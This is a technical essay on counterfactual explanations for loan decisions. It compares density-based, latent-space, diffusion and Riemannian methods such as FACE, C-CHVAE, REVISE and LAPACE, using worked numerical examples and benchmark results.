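Pawelczyk and colleagues show what happens when a search for the smallest change ignores the data. They generated 10,000 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, in three round clusters. A fixed rule approves every point whose x₂ is above 6. The smallest change that gets a rejected point approved is therefore to raise x₂ to just over 6 and leave x₁ unchanged.

Growing Spheres and the method of Ustun and colleagues made almost identical proposals for people in the lower right cluster, moving them to the upper right corner, where the data-generating process puts practically nobody. C-CHVAE mostly moved them to places where the data are dense.

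Avoiding the corner means moving farther. Suppose someone in the lower right cluster is at (9, 1) and the nearest well-populated spot above the line is at (2, 8). The distance is 5 to the corner and √(7² + 7²), or about 9.9, to the populated spot.

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the corner is unattainable because it contains no data. But the rule approves everyone in the corner, and the experiment does not establish whether someone could raise x₂ without changing x₁. If x₂ were savings and x₁ were age, many people could. The experiment shows that the two methods produce counterfactuals in a region without data, but the claim that nobody can reach that region is an assumption.

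### A path as well as a destination

A counterfactual may be hard to reach even if many real people are close to it, when there is nobody between them and the person seeking the change. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. The paper therefore requires a path of short steps from the applicant to the counterfactual through well-populated regions of the data.

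Their method, FACE, treats every person in the data as a node in a graph and joins two people if they are at most ε apart. In their experiments, the weight of the link between xᵢ and xⱼ is

w_ij = −log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where p is the estimated density of the data, taken at the midpoint and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Low density makes −log p large, so a step across thin ground counts as longer than it is. The candidates are people whom the model places in the desired class with enough confidence and who live in a dense enough region. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, then picks the candidate with the lowest total weight.

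Take the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000, whose lender requires income minus three times debt to reach 30. Let ε be 6, in thousands of pounds. Two approved people pass the thresholds: one earns £30,000 and owes nothing, and the other earns £39,000 and owes £2,000. With natural logarithms and invented densities, the links are:

| Step (income, debt) | Distance | Density at midpoint | Weight |
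|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 5) to (30, 0) | 5.00 | 0.05 | 14.98 |
| (30, 5) to (33, 4) | 3.16 | 0.5 | 2.19 |
| (33, 4) to (36, 3) | 3.16 | 0.5 | 2.19 |
| (36, 3) to (39, 2) | 3.16 | 0.5 | 2.19 |

The three steps to (39, 2) add up to 6.58, so FACE recommends that profile over the debt-free one, even though (39, 2) is almost twice as far from the applicant. The path also gives the applicant two intermediate stages to aim for.

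The result depends on how the densities are scaled. If every density were a hundredth as large, the route to (39, 2) would weigh about 50 and the step to (30, 0) about 38, so the recommendation would flip even though the data were the same.

Checking only the midpoint of a step can also miss a low-density gap elsewhere along it. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) requires the density to stay above a threshold along the whole line or, in a looser version, only on average. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the negative log-likelihood over every small segment of the path.

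FACE counts a change of a given size as smaller in a region with many data points, while percentile shifts count it as larger, so the two cannot both be measuring effort. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on a toy data set and on images of handwritten digits, where the path from a zero to an eight passed through other zeros. Neither test involved a person trying to follow a path.

### What other people's data leave out

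All of these tests except percentile shifts use where people are to infer where a person can go. *DCFO* (2025), which describes a method for explaining outliers, says only that an empty region "might imply that the region is challenging to reach". The region might also be empty because nobody had a reason to go there, or because the people who belong in it never apply to this lender and so are missing from the data.

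A rare change can be easy. Suppose the applicant who owes £5,000 also has £5,000 in a savings account that her lender's model ignores. She can clear the debt at once, and her score will reach 30. FACE gave this step a weight of 14.98 because few people with her income owe about £2,500, but she would never have to owe that amount. Each point on a FACE path is a different person, and none of them need ever have moved from one point to the next.

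A common profile can also be out of reach. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) gives the example of advising an applicant to get a master's degree with no change in age. Many people her age may have one, so the profile is plausible, but she would be older by the time she finished. Similarly, "decrease age by 3 years" can pass a test of whether each point along the path is common, since plenty of people are one, two and three years younger, even though she cannot reduce her age.

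Mahajan and colleagues built an experiment around this problem. They sampled 15,691 people from the Adult dataset so that high earners tended to be younger, then searched for counterfactuals with a high income. CEM, a method that uses a model of the data to keep its proposals realistic, met their constraints on age and education only about 40% of the time. Their own methods, which received either the constraints or examples labelled as feasible or infeasible, did better. Because they chose the sample so that the pattern in the data conflicted with the age constraint, the 40% figure doesn't indicate how often CEM would meet such constraints in ordinary lending. The experiment does show that a search that follows the data can produce impossible advice.

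FACE has a partial defence, because the user can supply a function that deletes impossible steps, such as becoming younger, and a person can delete others, such as getting divorced. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this knowledge essential for a useful counterfactual. But these restrictions, rather than the density, rule out the impossible advice. Recent methods separate the two more explicitly. *P²CE* distinguishes feasible changes, which the individual can achieve, from plausible ones, and Markou and colleagues combine the local outlier factor with separate constraints on how features may change.

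### Predictions where the data are thin

Plausibility also has a justification unrelated to effort. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary. If the training data include nobody with a certain combination of features, the model's prediction for that combination is an extrapolation, and a counterfactual there depends on it. The applicant may do everything the lender asked, get the loan and then default. Laugel and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where an explanation with no basis in existing cases would be useless to a physician and possibly dangerous.

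A guess is also more likely to change when the lender replaces its model. Pawelczyk and colleagues studied predictive multiplicity, the existence of several almost equally accurate models for one task. They generated counterfactuals for one model and checked whether these stayed valid under others, using two sets of credit data to compare C-CHVAE with Growing Spheres and the method of Ustun and colleagues. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals stayed valid more often than those of the other two methods under almost all the alternative models. The exception occurred on one data set, when the counterfactuals were generated for a random forest and the new model was linear.

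An applicant who needs months to carry out a recommendation benefits from this even if the change is no easier to make. But it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from plausibility. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals also required larger changes, and a counterfactual well past the decision boundary can stay valid if the boundary shifts slightly, whether or not the data contain similar people. A fair test would compare plausible and implausible counterfactuals that clear the boundary by the same margin.

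## How do protected features shape the latent space?

C-CHVAE searches a latent space, the short numerical codes that a generative model has learned for its data, and turns each code it tries back into a full record. Its proposals therefore tend to resemble real people more than they would if it searched the features directly. *Towards User Empowerment*, a 2019 workshop paper by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and colleagues, introduced the method, and their fuller 2020 version included the definition of attainability. The name stands for "counterfactual conditional heterogeneous variational autoencoder". "Heterogeneous" refers to the mixture of amounts, counts and categories in a typical loan application. "Conditional" means that the model takes the protected features as given, so two people with the same income but different protected features can be at different latent distances from the same approval.

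### From a record to a code and back

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a record x into a code z, which usually has fewer numbers than the record, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Training makes the approximation as close as possible. Because a short code can't store every feature separately, the networks have to use regularities in the data. If people with high incomes also tend to have high credit limits and large mortgages, one number in the code can represent most of the variation in all three features, and changing that number changes them together.

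In a plain autoencoder, values between the training examples' codes may be meaningless. If one applicant's code is 3.1 and another's is 3.2, the decoder could still return nonsense for 3.15, because training never required it to decode that value. This is a problem for a search that tries new codes.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces the problem by having the encoder return a small bell curve for each number in the code, with a mean m and a standard deviation s. During training, the code is a random draw from these curves, so the decoder has to handle nearby codes too. Training also pulls the curves towards a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), which is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quantity that training maximises is

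E[log p(x|z)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for this person, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the original record, and E is an average over random draws of z. The whole expression cannot exceed log p(x), the log-probability of the record under the model, so it is called the evidence lower bound.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder's output is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, maximising this term is the same as minimising the squared error. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For a single number in the code and a standard normal prior, it equals

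½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A code with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 3.81. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.44. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, there is no penalty, but the code carries no information about the person. Training with the first term alone would bring back the isolated codes of a plain autoencoder, and training with the second alone would give everyone the same curve.

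Engineers can adjust the balance by weighting the second term. In *TABCF*, Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) lower this weight from 0.001 to 0.00001 during training because they value accurate reconstruction more than codes that follow the prior exactly.

### What C-CHVAE encodes and what it rebuilds

C-CHVAE splits each record into protected features, xᵖ, and free features, xᶠ, and models how the free features vary among people with the same protected features. In Give Me Some Credit, a data set of 150,000 borrowers, Pawelczyk and colleagues protected age and the number of dependents and left eight financial features free. They argue that a feature nobody can change may still affect what is attainable. Their example is that some drugs work differently in men and women, so a patient's sex should influence which counterfactuals the search considers.

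The encoder takes the protected and free features together, estimates which of several clusters the person belongs to, and returns a code z. The prior is a Gaussian mixture, with one bell curve per cluster, each with its own centre and all equally likely in advance. People with similar records tend to end up in the same cluster, so a small change to someone's code should give the code of a similar person. Pawelczyk and colleagues used five clusters and codes of six numbers for Give Me Some Credit. For HELOC, a data set on home-equity credit, they used codes of ten numbers and one cluster, which reduces the mixture to a single bell curve.

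The decoder receives the latent code and the unchanged protected features, and rebuilds only the free features. The protected features pass from the original record into the counterfactual, so changing the code cannot alter them.

With c for the cluster, the training objective becomes

E[Σ_d log p(xᶠ_d | z, c, xᵖ)] − E[KL(q(z|c, xᶠ, xᵖ) ‖ p(z|c))] − KL(q(c|xᶠ, xᵖ) ‖ p(c))

The sum runs over the free features and rewards accurate reconstruction of each. The middle term keeps a person's code near the centre of their cluster. The last term penalises confident assignments, so training produces them only where they improve the rest of the objective enough to offset the penalty. Assigning someone to one of five clusters with certainty incurs a penalty of ln 5, about 1.6.

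Each free feature has a probability distribution suited to its type:

| Type of feature | Example | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Any real number | change in balance since last year | normal |
| Positive amount | monthly income | log-normal |
| Count | number of late payments | Poisson |
| Category | occupation | multinomial logit, which gives each category a probability |

Ordered categories, such as levels of education, have their own distribution. An income modelled as log-normal cannot be negative, and a count modelled as Poisson is always a whole number of zero or more. The objective adds up log-probabilities, so nobody has to decide how many pounds of income equal a change of occupation. Pawelczyk and colleagues present this as an advantage because experts disagree about such distances. But the engineer still chooses the distributions, the length of the code and the number of clusters,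 all of which affect which codes are close together.

### Searching in shells

To advise someone, C-CHVAE encodes their record to get a starting code ẑ and then looks for a new code in a shell around it:

S(ẑ, r₁, r₂) = {z : r₁ ≤ ‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ r₂}

The search runs as follows:

1. Draw a set number of random codes from the innermost shell.
2. Decode each one using the person's own protected features.
3. Run each resulting record through the lender's classifier.
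4. If any record gets a different decision, return the one whose code is closest to ẑ.
5. Otherwise, move outwards to the next shell and repeat.

This is the Growing Spheres procedure applied to latent codes instead of features. It needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works with models without gradients, such as decision trees.

The workshop paper defined the best counterfactual as the one whose reconstructed free features differed least from the person's current ones. The algorithm in the 2020 paper instead returns the one with the smallest change in the latent code. The two rules can select different records, because a small change in the latent code may produce a large change in some features.

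The search can also miss the nearest code. If each code has two numbers, a sixth of all directions lie within 30 degrees of the best one. With six numbers, only about 0.6% do, so a limited number of random draws may include none of these directions.

If the search goes outside the range of values in the training codes without finding a change of decision, it stops and reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. This check is loose. For example, if each of six numbers ranges from −3.5 to 3.5 in the training data, a code with all six at 3.5 passes, although it is 8.6 units from the centre and probably no real person is near it.

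In the experiment with the empty corner, the training codes had three peaks, and the counterfactuals' codes gathered around the two peaks that decode to points near the decision boundary.

### Two people who earn £40,000

Pawelczyk and colleagues assume that the prior does not depend on the protected features. Training therefore pulls everyone's codes towards the same distribution, whatever their age or sex. The decoder already receives the protected features, so repeating them in the code would increase the penalty for departing from that distribution without improving the reconstruction. Training thus favours codes that describe how a person differs from others with the same protected features. *LeapFactual* (2025) describes a contrasting case, in which an image model that isn't conditioned on class mixes class-related information with everything else in the code.

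Suppose income is the only free feature, and the only protected feature is membership of group A or group B. In thousands of pounds, incomes in group A have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. In group B the mean is 35 and the standard deviation is 10. Both follow a normal distribution, and the lender approves anyone who earns at least 60. With a standard normal prior, an ideal decoder would compute

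- income = 50 + 20z for group A
- income = 35 + 10z for group B

One person from each group earns 40, so both need a rise of 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Code at an income of 40 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Code at an income of 60 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Latent distance | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the group earning at least 60 | 31% | 0.6% |

The person in group B is twice as far from approval as the person in group A. If the encoder saw only income, it would give both people the same code, and the distances would be equal. For example, if the groups were the same size and the code standardised income across everyone, the overall standard deviation would be 17.5 and both distances would be about 1.14. (In real data, other free features such as occupation may be related to group membership, and then the codes could differ even without conditioning.)

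The distances of 1 and 2 show how unusual the new income would be within each group, but not how hard it would be for either person to get a raise. Percentile shifts are another way to measure how unusual a change is. Within their own groups, the person in group A would climb 38 points, from the 31st percentile to the 69th, and the person in group B would climb 30, from the 69th to the 99th. By this measure, the change in group A is larger. The two measures disagree because percentile shifts give little weight to moves through income ranges with few people.

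Conditioning can also determine whether someone gets any advice. If approval required an income of 75, the person in group A would need a code of 1.25 and the person in group B a code of 4. Only about one person in 30,000 has a code of 4 or more. With 1,000 people from each group in the training data, the highest code would probably be below 4, so the search would give the person in group A a recommendation and report failure to the person in group B. We cannot tell from the latent space whether it is fair for a lender to treat them differently in this way.

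Real models only approximate this example. If the weight on the Kullback–Leibler terms is very low, as in TABCF, training does little to standardise the codes within each group. The groups may also be spread unevenly over the clusters. Engineers therefore have to measure how far apart two groups are in a trained model.

### Measuring distance in the features or in the codes

The latent distances in the example matter because C-CHVAE uses them to choose the counterfactual. REVISE, a slightly earlier method by Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, also searches a latent space but measures distance between the original and rebuilt features. It minimises

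ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ c(x, G(z))

where G is the decoder, ℓ measures how far the classifier is from the desired decision, and c is a distance in the original features. (Here λ is the weight on the distance, whereas Wachter and colleagues put it on the missed target.) REVISE starts from the person's own code and changes it by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the total fastest. It stops once the decision changes.

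If REVISE used the two decoders from the example, the distance to an income of 60 would be 20 for both people. Conditioning would affect only the speed of the search. In group A, the same change in the code moves income twice as far and the gradient with respect to the code is twice as large, so each step changes income four times as much. Both searches would still end just past 60 if the steps were small enough.

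Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, simplified the method to create a baseline. They used a plain autoencoder with no prior, and their search reduced only the gap between the classifier's output and a target probability. The search had no distance term to keep the result close to the original, but it started at the original's latent code and stopped when it reached the target. They tested it on images of handwritten fours and nines, where no feature needed protecting.

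TABCF instead penalises both distances. Its search adds the L1 distance between the original and rebuilt features to the L2 distance between the latent codes, each with a weight of 1. An applicant's counterfactual must then be close both in its features and according to what the model has learned about the population. But someone has to choose the two weights, which determine how much latent distance matters relative to a change in income.

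### Building the decision into the codes

C-CHVAE's generative model doesn't use the lender's decisions until the search begins. *CRUDS* (Downs, Chu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that includes the outcome from the start, in order to avoid three ways a search like REVISE can fail. The search can stop in a gap between two groups of people, cross the nearest stretch of the decision boundary instead of heading for a region where approved people are common, or get stuck at the edge of the region that the decoder can produce.

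CRUDS divides the latent code into a part w that helps to predict the outcome and a part z for everything else. Training penalises information about the outcome in z. To produce a counterfactual, the method keeps the applicant's z, draws a new w from the distribution for people with the good outcome, and decodes the two together. It repeats this many times and summarises the results as a short set of rules. No step minimises a distance, so each counterfactual should resemble the applicant only in the respects that z preserves.

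CRUDS learns w from the outcomes in a labelled data set, without access to the classifier. In *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) train on the classifier's own predictions instead. The difference matters when the lender's model makes mistakes. If the model would refuse someone who would have repaid, CRUDS groups that person with the good outcomes, while the method trained on predictions groups them with the refusals. An applicant who wants to know how to get approved needs the method trained on predictions.

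Their generative model, like C-CHVAE's, has a mixture of bell curves as its prior. But each curve belongs to one decision, so approved and refused people have separate clusters, with five for each decision in the experiments. The centres of the approved clusters act as typical successful applicants. Their search method, LAPACE, draws a straight line from the applicant's code z_x to each of these centres z_c:

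z(τ) = (1 − τ)z_x + τz_c

It decodes a series of points along each line, from τ = 0 at the applicant to τ = 1 at the centre. The applicant can choose the first point that the classifier approves, which requires less change, or a later one that is more typical of approved people.

Every applicant's lines lead to the same five centres. If one centre decodes to a 45-year-old man with a high income, moving a 30-year-old woman along the line to that centre shifts her age and sex towards his as well as her income. C-CHVAE's design prevents this, whereas LAPACE has to correct it along the way.

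Other recent methods generate counterfactuals without a search. *AVCG* (2026) conditions the code on the person's record and the desired decision, then produces a counterfactual in a single pass through the network. Different random codes give the person several options. *From Search to Sampling* (2025) learns the distribution of suitable counterfactuals for a given person and samples from it, whereas earlier methods learned the distribution of the data and then searched.

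### Keeping a feature fixed

The simplest way to protect a feature is to restore its original value. Markou and colleagues exclude immutable attributes such as race from the features their VAE modifies, and restore them before passing the record to the classifier. However, a restored value can conflict with the rest of the record. For example, if a search produces a record with 25 years of credit history and the program then restores the applicant's age of 30, the record implies that the applicant started borrowing at age five.

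CRUDS instead discards any sample that breaks a constraint. This is easy to understand and works with any rule a program can check, but it can be wasteful. If one sample in 50 keeps the applicant's age and one in ten of those also keeps the number of dependents, only two of 1,000 samples remain.

LAPACE uses a function g that is zero or less when a constraint is satisfied. Whenever a decoded point violates it, the program adjusts the code:

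z ← z − η∇g(D(z))

Here D is the decoder and η is a small step size. The correction repeats until the constraint holds or the program reaches a maximum number of attempts, so it can fail. Jiang and colleagues tested it with constraints that kept a feature within a range or required one feature to exceed another. Holding age at exactly 30 is harder, because a decoder that rebuilds every feature rarely reproduces a value exactly.

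*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) presents TDCE, a method that does not use a latent code. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove random noise from records. TDCE adds noise to the applicant's record, then removes it step by step, adjusting each step to make approval more likely. For numerical features, the paper's formula also pulls the result towards the original record, although the printed algorithm omits this. For categorical features, TDCE replaces the single 1 and the zeros of one-hot encoding with positive fractions that add up to 1, because a gradient cannot pass through a sudden jump between categories.

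Zhang and colleagues point out that simply overwriting the protected features can produce records unlike any in the data. So at each step they insert a copy of the original protected features with the amount of noise appropriate to that step:

x_t = m · x_guided + (1 − m) · x_noisy

The mask m is 1 for free features and 0 for protected ones. Suppose age is protected and an applicant's age is one standard deviation above average. When a quarter of a record's variance comes from the original data and the rest from noise, the inserted age is 0.5 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.87. Near the end of denoising it is almost exactly 1, and the last step restores the true value. The network receives this increasingly precise age while it is still generating the income and debts, so it can adjust them to fit.

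| Method | What the generative model is conditioned on | Distance used to choose the result | How protected features stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | nothing in the basic version | original features | no mechanism in the basic version |
| C-CHVAE | protected features | codes | the decoder does not rebuild them |
| CRUDS | outcome in the data | none | discards samples that change them |
| Latent-CF | nothing | none | no mechanism |
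| TABCF | nothing | both | left to future work |
| LAPACE | classifier's decision | none, the person picks a point on a line | corrects the code after a violation |
| TDCE | nothing, the classifier steers each step | original features | inserts noisy copies, then the true values |

These designs also differ in how easily someone can change the list of protected features. An applicant who cares for a parent might tell the lender that she cannot work longer hours. With CRUDS, LAPACE or TDCE, the lender can add working hours to the constraints for her alone. C-CHVAE's encoder and decoder depend on a particular division into protected and free features, so the lender would have to train a new model or add a filter to the search.

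A lender can also change the classifier. If the classifier's decisions do not depend on age, holding age fixed removes no useful options. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way to train classifiers to rely less on protected features. On one credit data set, this reduced the model's sensitivity to age to zero. The average change needed to reach a counterfactual fell by up to about 66% on Give Me Some Credit, but it rose on two other data sets, probably because the training also favored more plausible counterfactuals.

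No method in the table determines which features to protect. Without protection, REVISE can give impossible advice. Downs and colleagues report that it told one applicant in a German credit data set to become younger. Joshi and colleagues had already added protection to a second version of REVISE, which uses a causal model and conditions on the protected features much as C-CHVAE does. They tested it on records of 11,984 pairs of twins with low birth weights, looking for changes that would have prevented a death in the first year. They protected the child's sex and month of birth and left 121 other variables free. In one case, the resulting advice was to reduce the mother's number of births before the twins from eight to one. The method could change this number because it was not protected. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the advice from this data set is not practical.

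## Does a short latent distance mean a small and realistic change?

C-CHVAE recommends the counterfactual whose code is closest to the applicant's own. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this kind of closeness latent distance. For two people with codes z_i and z_j, it is

‖z_i − z_j‖_p

The latent distance is an ordinary L^p distance applied to codes instead of features. If the codes are (0.5, 1.0) and (0.8, 0.6), the Euclidean latent distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

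The main appeal of latent distance is that nobody has to decide by hand how large a change of occupation is. An encoder can learn from the data that nurses and teachers have similar incomes, hours and debts, and give them similar codes, so the distance between the two occupations is short.

But a code has fewer numbers than the record it stands for, so it leaves out some details, and two applicants who differ only in those details have a latent distance of zero. A short step also does not guarantee that the change will end at a typical code. Suppose codes have two numbers, the prior is a standard normal distribution, and an applicant's code is 3 units from the centre. A step of 1 unit could take her to a point 2 units from the centre or to one 4 units away. The prior density is about 400 times as high at 2 units as at 4.

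### The decoder sets the scale

Suppose the code is a single number z, and the decoder computes income in thousands of pounds as e^z. C-CHVAE can behave much like this, because it models income as log-normal, with a median of e raised to a number that the network outputs. A step of 0.5 from z = 3 raises income by about £13,000, from £20,000 to £33,000. The same step from z = 4 raises it by about £35,000, from £55,000 to £90,000.

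Both steps raise income by 65% because of the decoder's formula. Nobody chose percentages as the way to compare raises, though a lender might argue that they are a fair one. If the decoder had computed income as 10z, a step of 0.5 would have added £5,000 whatever the starting income.

Different decoders, each with its own arrangement of codes, can describe the same data equally well, so the data do not determine which decoder the lender ends up with. Distances between codes can therefore differ each time a model is trained. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch twice on the same measurements of gene activity in cells. Both versions found similar clusters of cells, but the distances between the clusters differed considerably.

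A twist of the latent space shows how. Take codes with two numbers and a standard normal prior, and let r be a code's distance from the centre. Now rotate every code around the centre by an angle of 30° × (r² − 1). Codes at r = 1 stay where they are, and codes at r = 2 turn by 90°. The prior density depends only on r, so the twisted codes follow exactly the same distribution as before. If the new decoder first undoes the twist and then does what the old one did, it produces the same records with the same probabilities. No amount of data could show which of the two models is right. Yet the distances differ:

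| | Original code | Distance from applicant | Twisted code | Distance from applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | (1, 0) | | (1, 0) | |
| Approved profile A | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | 2.24 |
| Approved profile B | (0, 1) | 1.41 | (0, 1) | 1.41 |

A search for the nearest code would recommend profile A with the original model and profile B with the twisted one. Training may favour one arrangement, because a VAE's encoder describes each number in the code with its own bell curve, and twisted codes may fit that form less well. But the arrangement that fits the encoder better won't necessarily give the shortest distances to the changes that are smallest and most realistic for applicants.

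Syrota and colleagues prove that the data can determine Euclidean distances between codes only if the decoder is flat. Roughly, the surface formed by all the records the decoder can produce must have no curvature of its own, like a sheet of paper rolled up but not stretched. Neural networks with several layers rarely produce such surfaces unless their designers force them to.

### Measuring the change in the record

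One repair is to keep searching among the codes but measure each step by how much it changes the decoded record. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, do this with the decoder's Jacobian, J, a table of how fast each decoded feature changes with each number in the code. For a very small step dz, the record changes by J dz, and the squared length of that change is

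dzᵀ (JᵀJ) dz

The matrix JᵀJ is a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring length that can vary from place to place. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps. If income is e^z, then J is also e^z. The path from z = 3 to 3.5 has length 13, and the path from z = 4 to 4.5 has length 35, so distance again matches the change in income. Twisting the codes doesn't change a path's length, because the path still passes through the same records.

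The geodesic distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them. It can be longer than the straight-line distance between the two decoded records. Suppose a decoder can only produce records on a half circle with a radius of 10 on a chart of income against savings. The two ends are 20 apart in a straight line, but the geodesic distance is 31.4, the length of the curve, because the decoder cannot produce the records on the straight line between them.

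Syrota and colleagues prove that the data do determine geodesic distances under certain assumptions. One is that no two codes produce the same record, which an ordinary VAE does not guarantee. They also trained 30 models with different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. They used a model that meets the assumptions for handwritten digits and a VAE that may not for photographs of faces. In both cases, geodesic distances varied less between models, relative to their average, than Euclidean distances did. However, computing each geodesic distance requires a separate optimisation.

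Pegios and colleagues also want paths to avoid regions without data. Their decoder returns an average record μ(z) and a spread σ(z), and they design the spread to grow quickly as z moves away from the training codes. The full metric is

M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the average and the spread. The second term makes paths longer where the spread changes quickly, as it does at the edge of an empty region. A path can still cross the gap if the way around is long enough.

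The search then moves the code in the direction −M⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the ordinary gradient of the gap between the classifier's output and the desired decision. Suppose a one-unit change in the first number in the code changes income by 10, a one-unit change in the second changes savings by 1, and the classifier responds equally to income and savings. If the spread is constant, an ordinary gradient step changes income 100 times as much as savings. Multiplying by M⁻¹ makes the two changes equal, as they would be if the search changed the features directly.

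Each step depends only on the metric at the current latent code, so the search may not find the counterfactual with the shortest geodesic distance. If the steps are small, the route does not depend on how the codes are arranged. The distance covered along the route still can, because Pegios and colleagues fix the length of each step in latent coordinates. Two models that differ only in how their codes are arranged could therefore reach different points after 100 steps.

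This repair also loses part of the appeal of latent distance. JᵀJ starts from Euclidean distance between records, so somebody again has to choose the units and how much a change of category counts. Pegios and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and reduced each categorical feature to a yes-or-no question. Leaving private industry then counts as much as going from the lowest weekly working hours in the data to the highest. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distance between records affects the result, but reply that most data come with units of measurement, which make the choice easier. This doesn't help with categorical features such as occupation, which have no units.

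### The Riemannian search on census and credit data

Pegios and colleagues first used an artificial surface with a hole in the middle of the data. An ordinary gradient search went through the hole, while the Riemannian search went around it. They then ran both searches for 7,859 people in Adult whom the classifier had correctly predicted to have low incomes, using codes of five numbers. Without any penalty on the distance from the person's own record, the averages were:

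| Search | Steps | Valid | L1 distance from the person | Distance to the nearest training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 99% | 2.97 | 0.20 |
| Riemannian | 50 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 99% | 3.37 | 0.33 |
| Riemannian | 100 | 96% | 1.44 | 0.06 |

The distances cover only valid counterfactuals, so the Riemannian results after 50 steps may come mostly from the easier cases. But after 100 steps, the search had succeeded in almost all cases, and the Riemannian counterfactuals were still much closer both to the person and to the data. The ordinary search also continued well past the decision boundary, which increased its distances, so Pegios and colleagues also compared the methods at equal levels of classifier confidence. The Riemannian search still did better on Adult.

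Much of this advantage disappears when the ordinary search penalizes distance, as REVISE does. The ordinary search's L1 distance then fell to 1.72 after 100 steps, compared with 1.17 for the Riemannian search with the same penalty. On Give Me Some Credit, the gains were smaller even without the penalty. The Riemannian search reduced the L1 distance from 1.79 to 1.52 after 100 steps, while the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 100% to 92%.

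None of these searches kept protected features fixed. Age was the only protected feature in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, and every search averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 violations per counterfactual, so nearly every counterfactual changed the person's age. Many of these changes may have been tiny reconstruction errors, but the counterfactual would still need correcting before the applicant could use it as advice.

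A variant of the method starts from a different distance between records, which measures a change by how much it alters the output of the classifier's last hidden layer. This removes the need to assign a size to a change of occupation, but the size then depends on the classifier. If the classifier does not use occupation, changing it adds no distance, even if the new occupation requires years of training. On Adult, the variant performed about as well as the basic version. On Give Me Some Credit, it had to move records farther to reach the same confidence.

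The weakness of both versions is easier to see in pictures, because anyone can tell whether a cat has turned into a dog. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, applied both versions to photographs of animals, faces and plant leaves. In many cases the label changed but the subject of the picture did not. These pictures were adversarial examples that the image generator could produce, so staying among realistic codes did not prevent the problem. Zaher and colleagues attribute it to the underlying distances. Pixel differences correspond poorly to what people see, and an ordinary classifier's internal features can change a lot in response to details people do not notice.

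Their own method measures distance using the internal features of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. It starts with a path to a real picture from the desired class, shortens that path, and then pulls its end back towards the original for as long as the new label holds. On the animal pictures, REVISE had the lowest Euclidean distance between pixels, 0.73 against 1.14 for the new method. When the researchers measured distance with a second attack-resistant network, REVISE scored 2.70 and the new method 0.31. This comparison favours a method that minimises the same kind of distance, but the pictures also support the result. With loan applications, a lender can't check by eye whether a distance makes sense.

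### C-CHVAE in comparison with other methods

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE with Growing Spheres, HCLS and the method of Ustun and colleagues on two datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE's share of outlier counterfactuals was up to 20 percentage points lower, and more of its counterfactuals were connected to correctly classified people with the good outcome. But its total and maximum percentile shifts were larger than those of the other methods. On HELOC, C-CHVAE again did best on outliers and connectedness but tended to require a larger maximum shift. Choosing the nearest code therefore produced more realistic records but not smaller changes.

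*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, also casts doubt on whether the changes are realistic. It tested 27 methods, each on up to 50 people per combination of data set and model. It measured the Euclidean distance from each person to the counterfactual, and the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training records. The table gives the results for linear models. CFVAE is the benchmark's name for a VAE method by Mahajan and colleagues.

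| Method | Credit: valid | Credit: distance from person | Credit: distance to data | Adult: valid | Adult: distance from person | Adult: distance to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 100% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 68% | 0.084 | 0.319 |
| REVISE | 94% | 0.358 | 0.272 | 80% | 0.796 | 0.407 |
| CRUDS | 100% | 1.633 | 0.242 | 26% | 2.141 | 0.383 |
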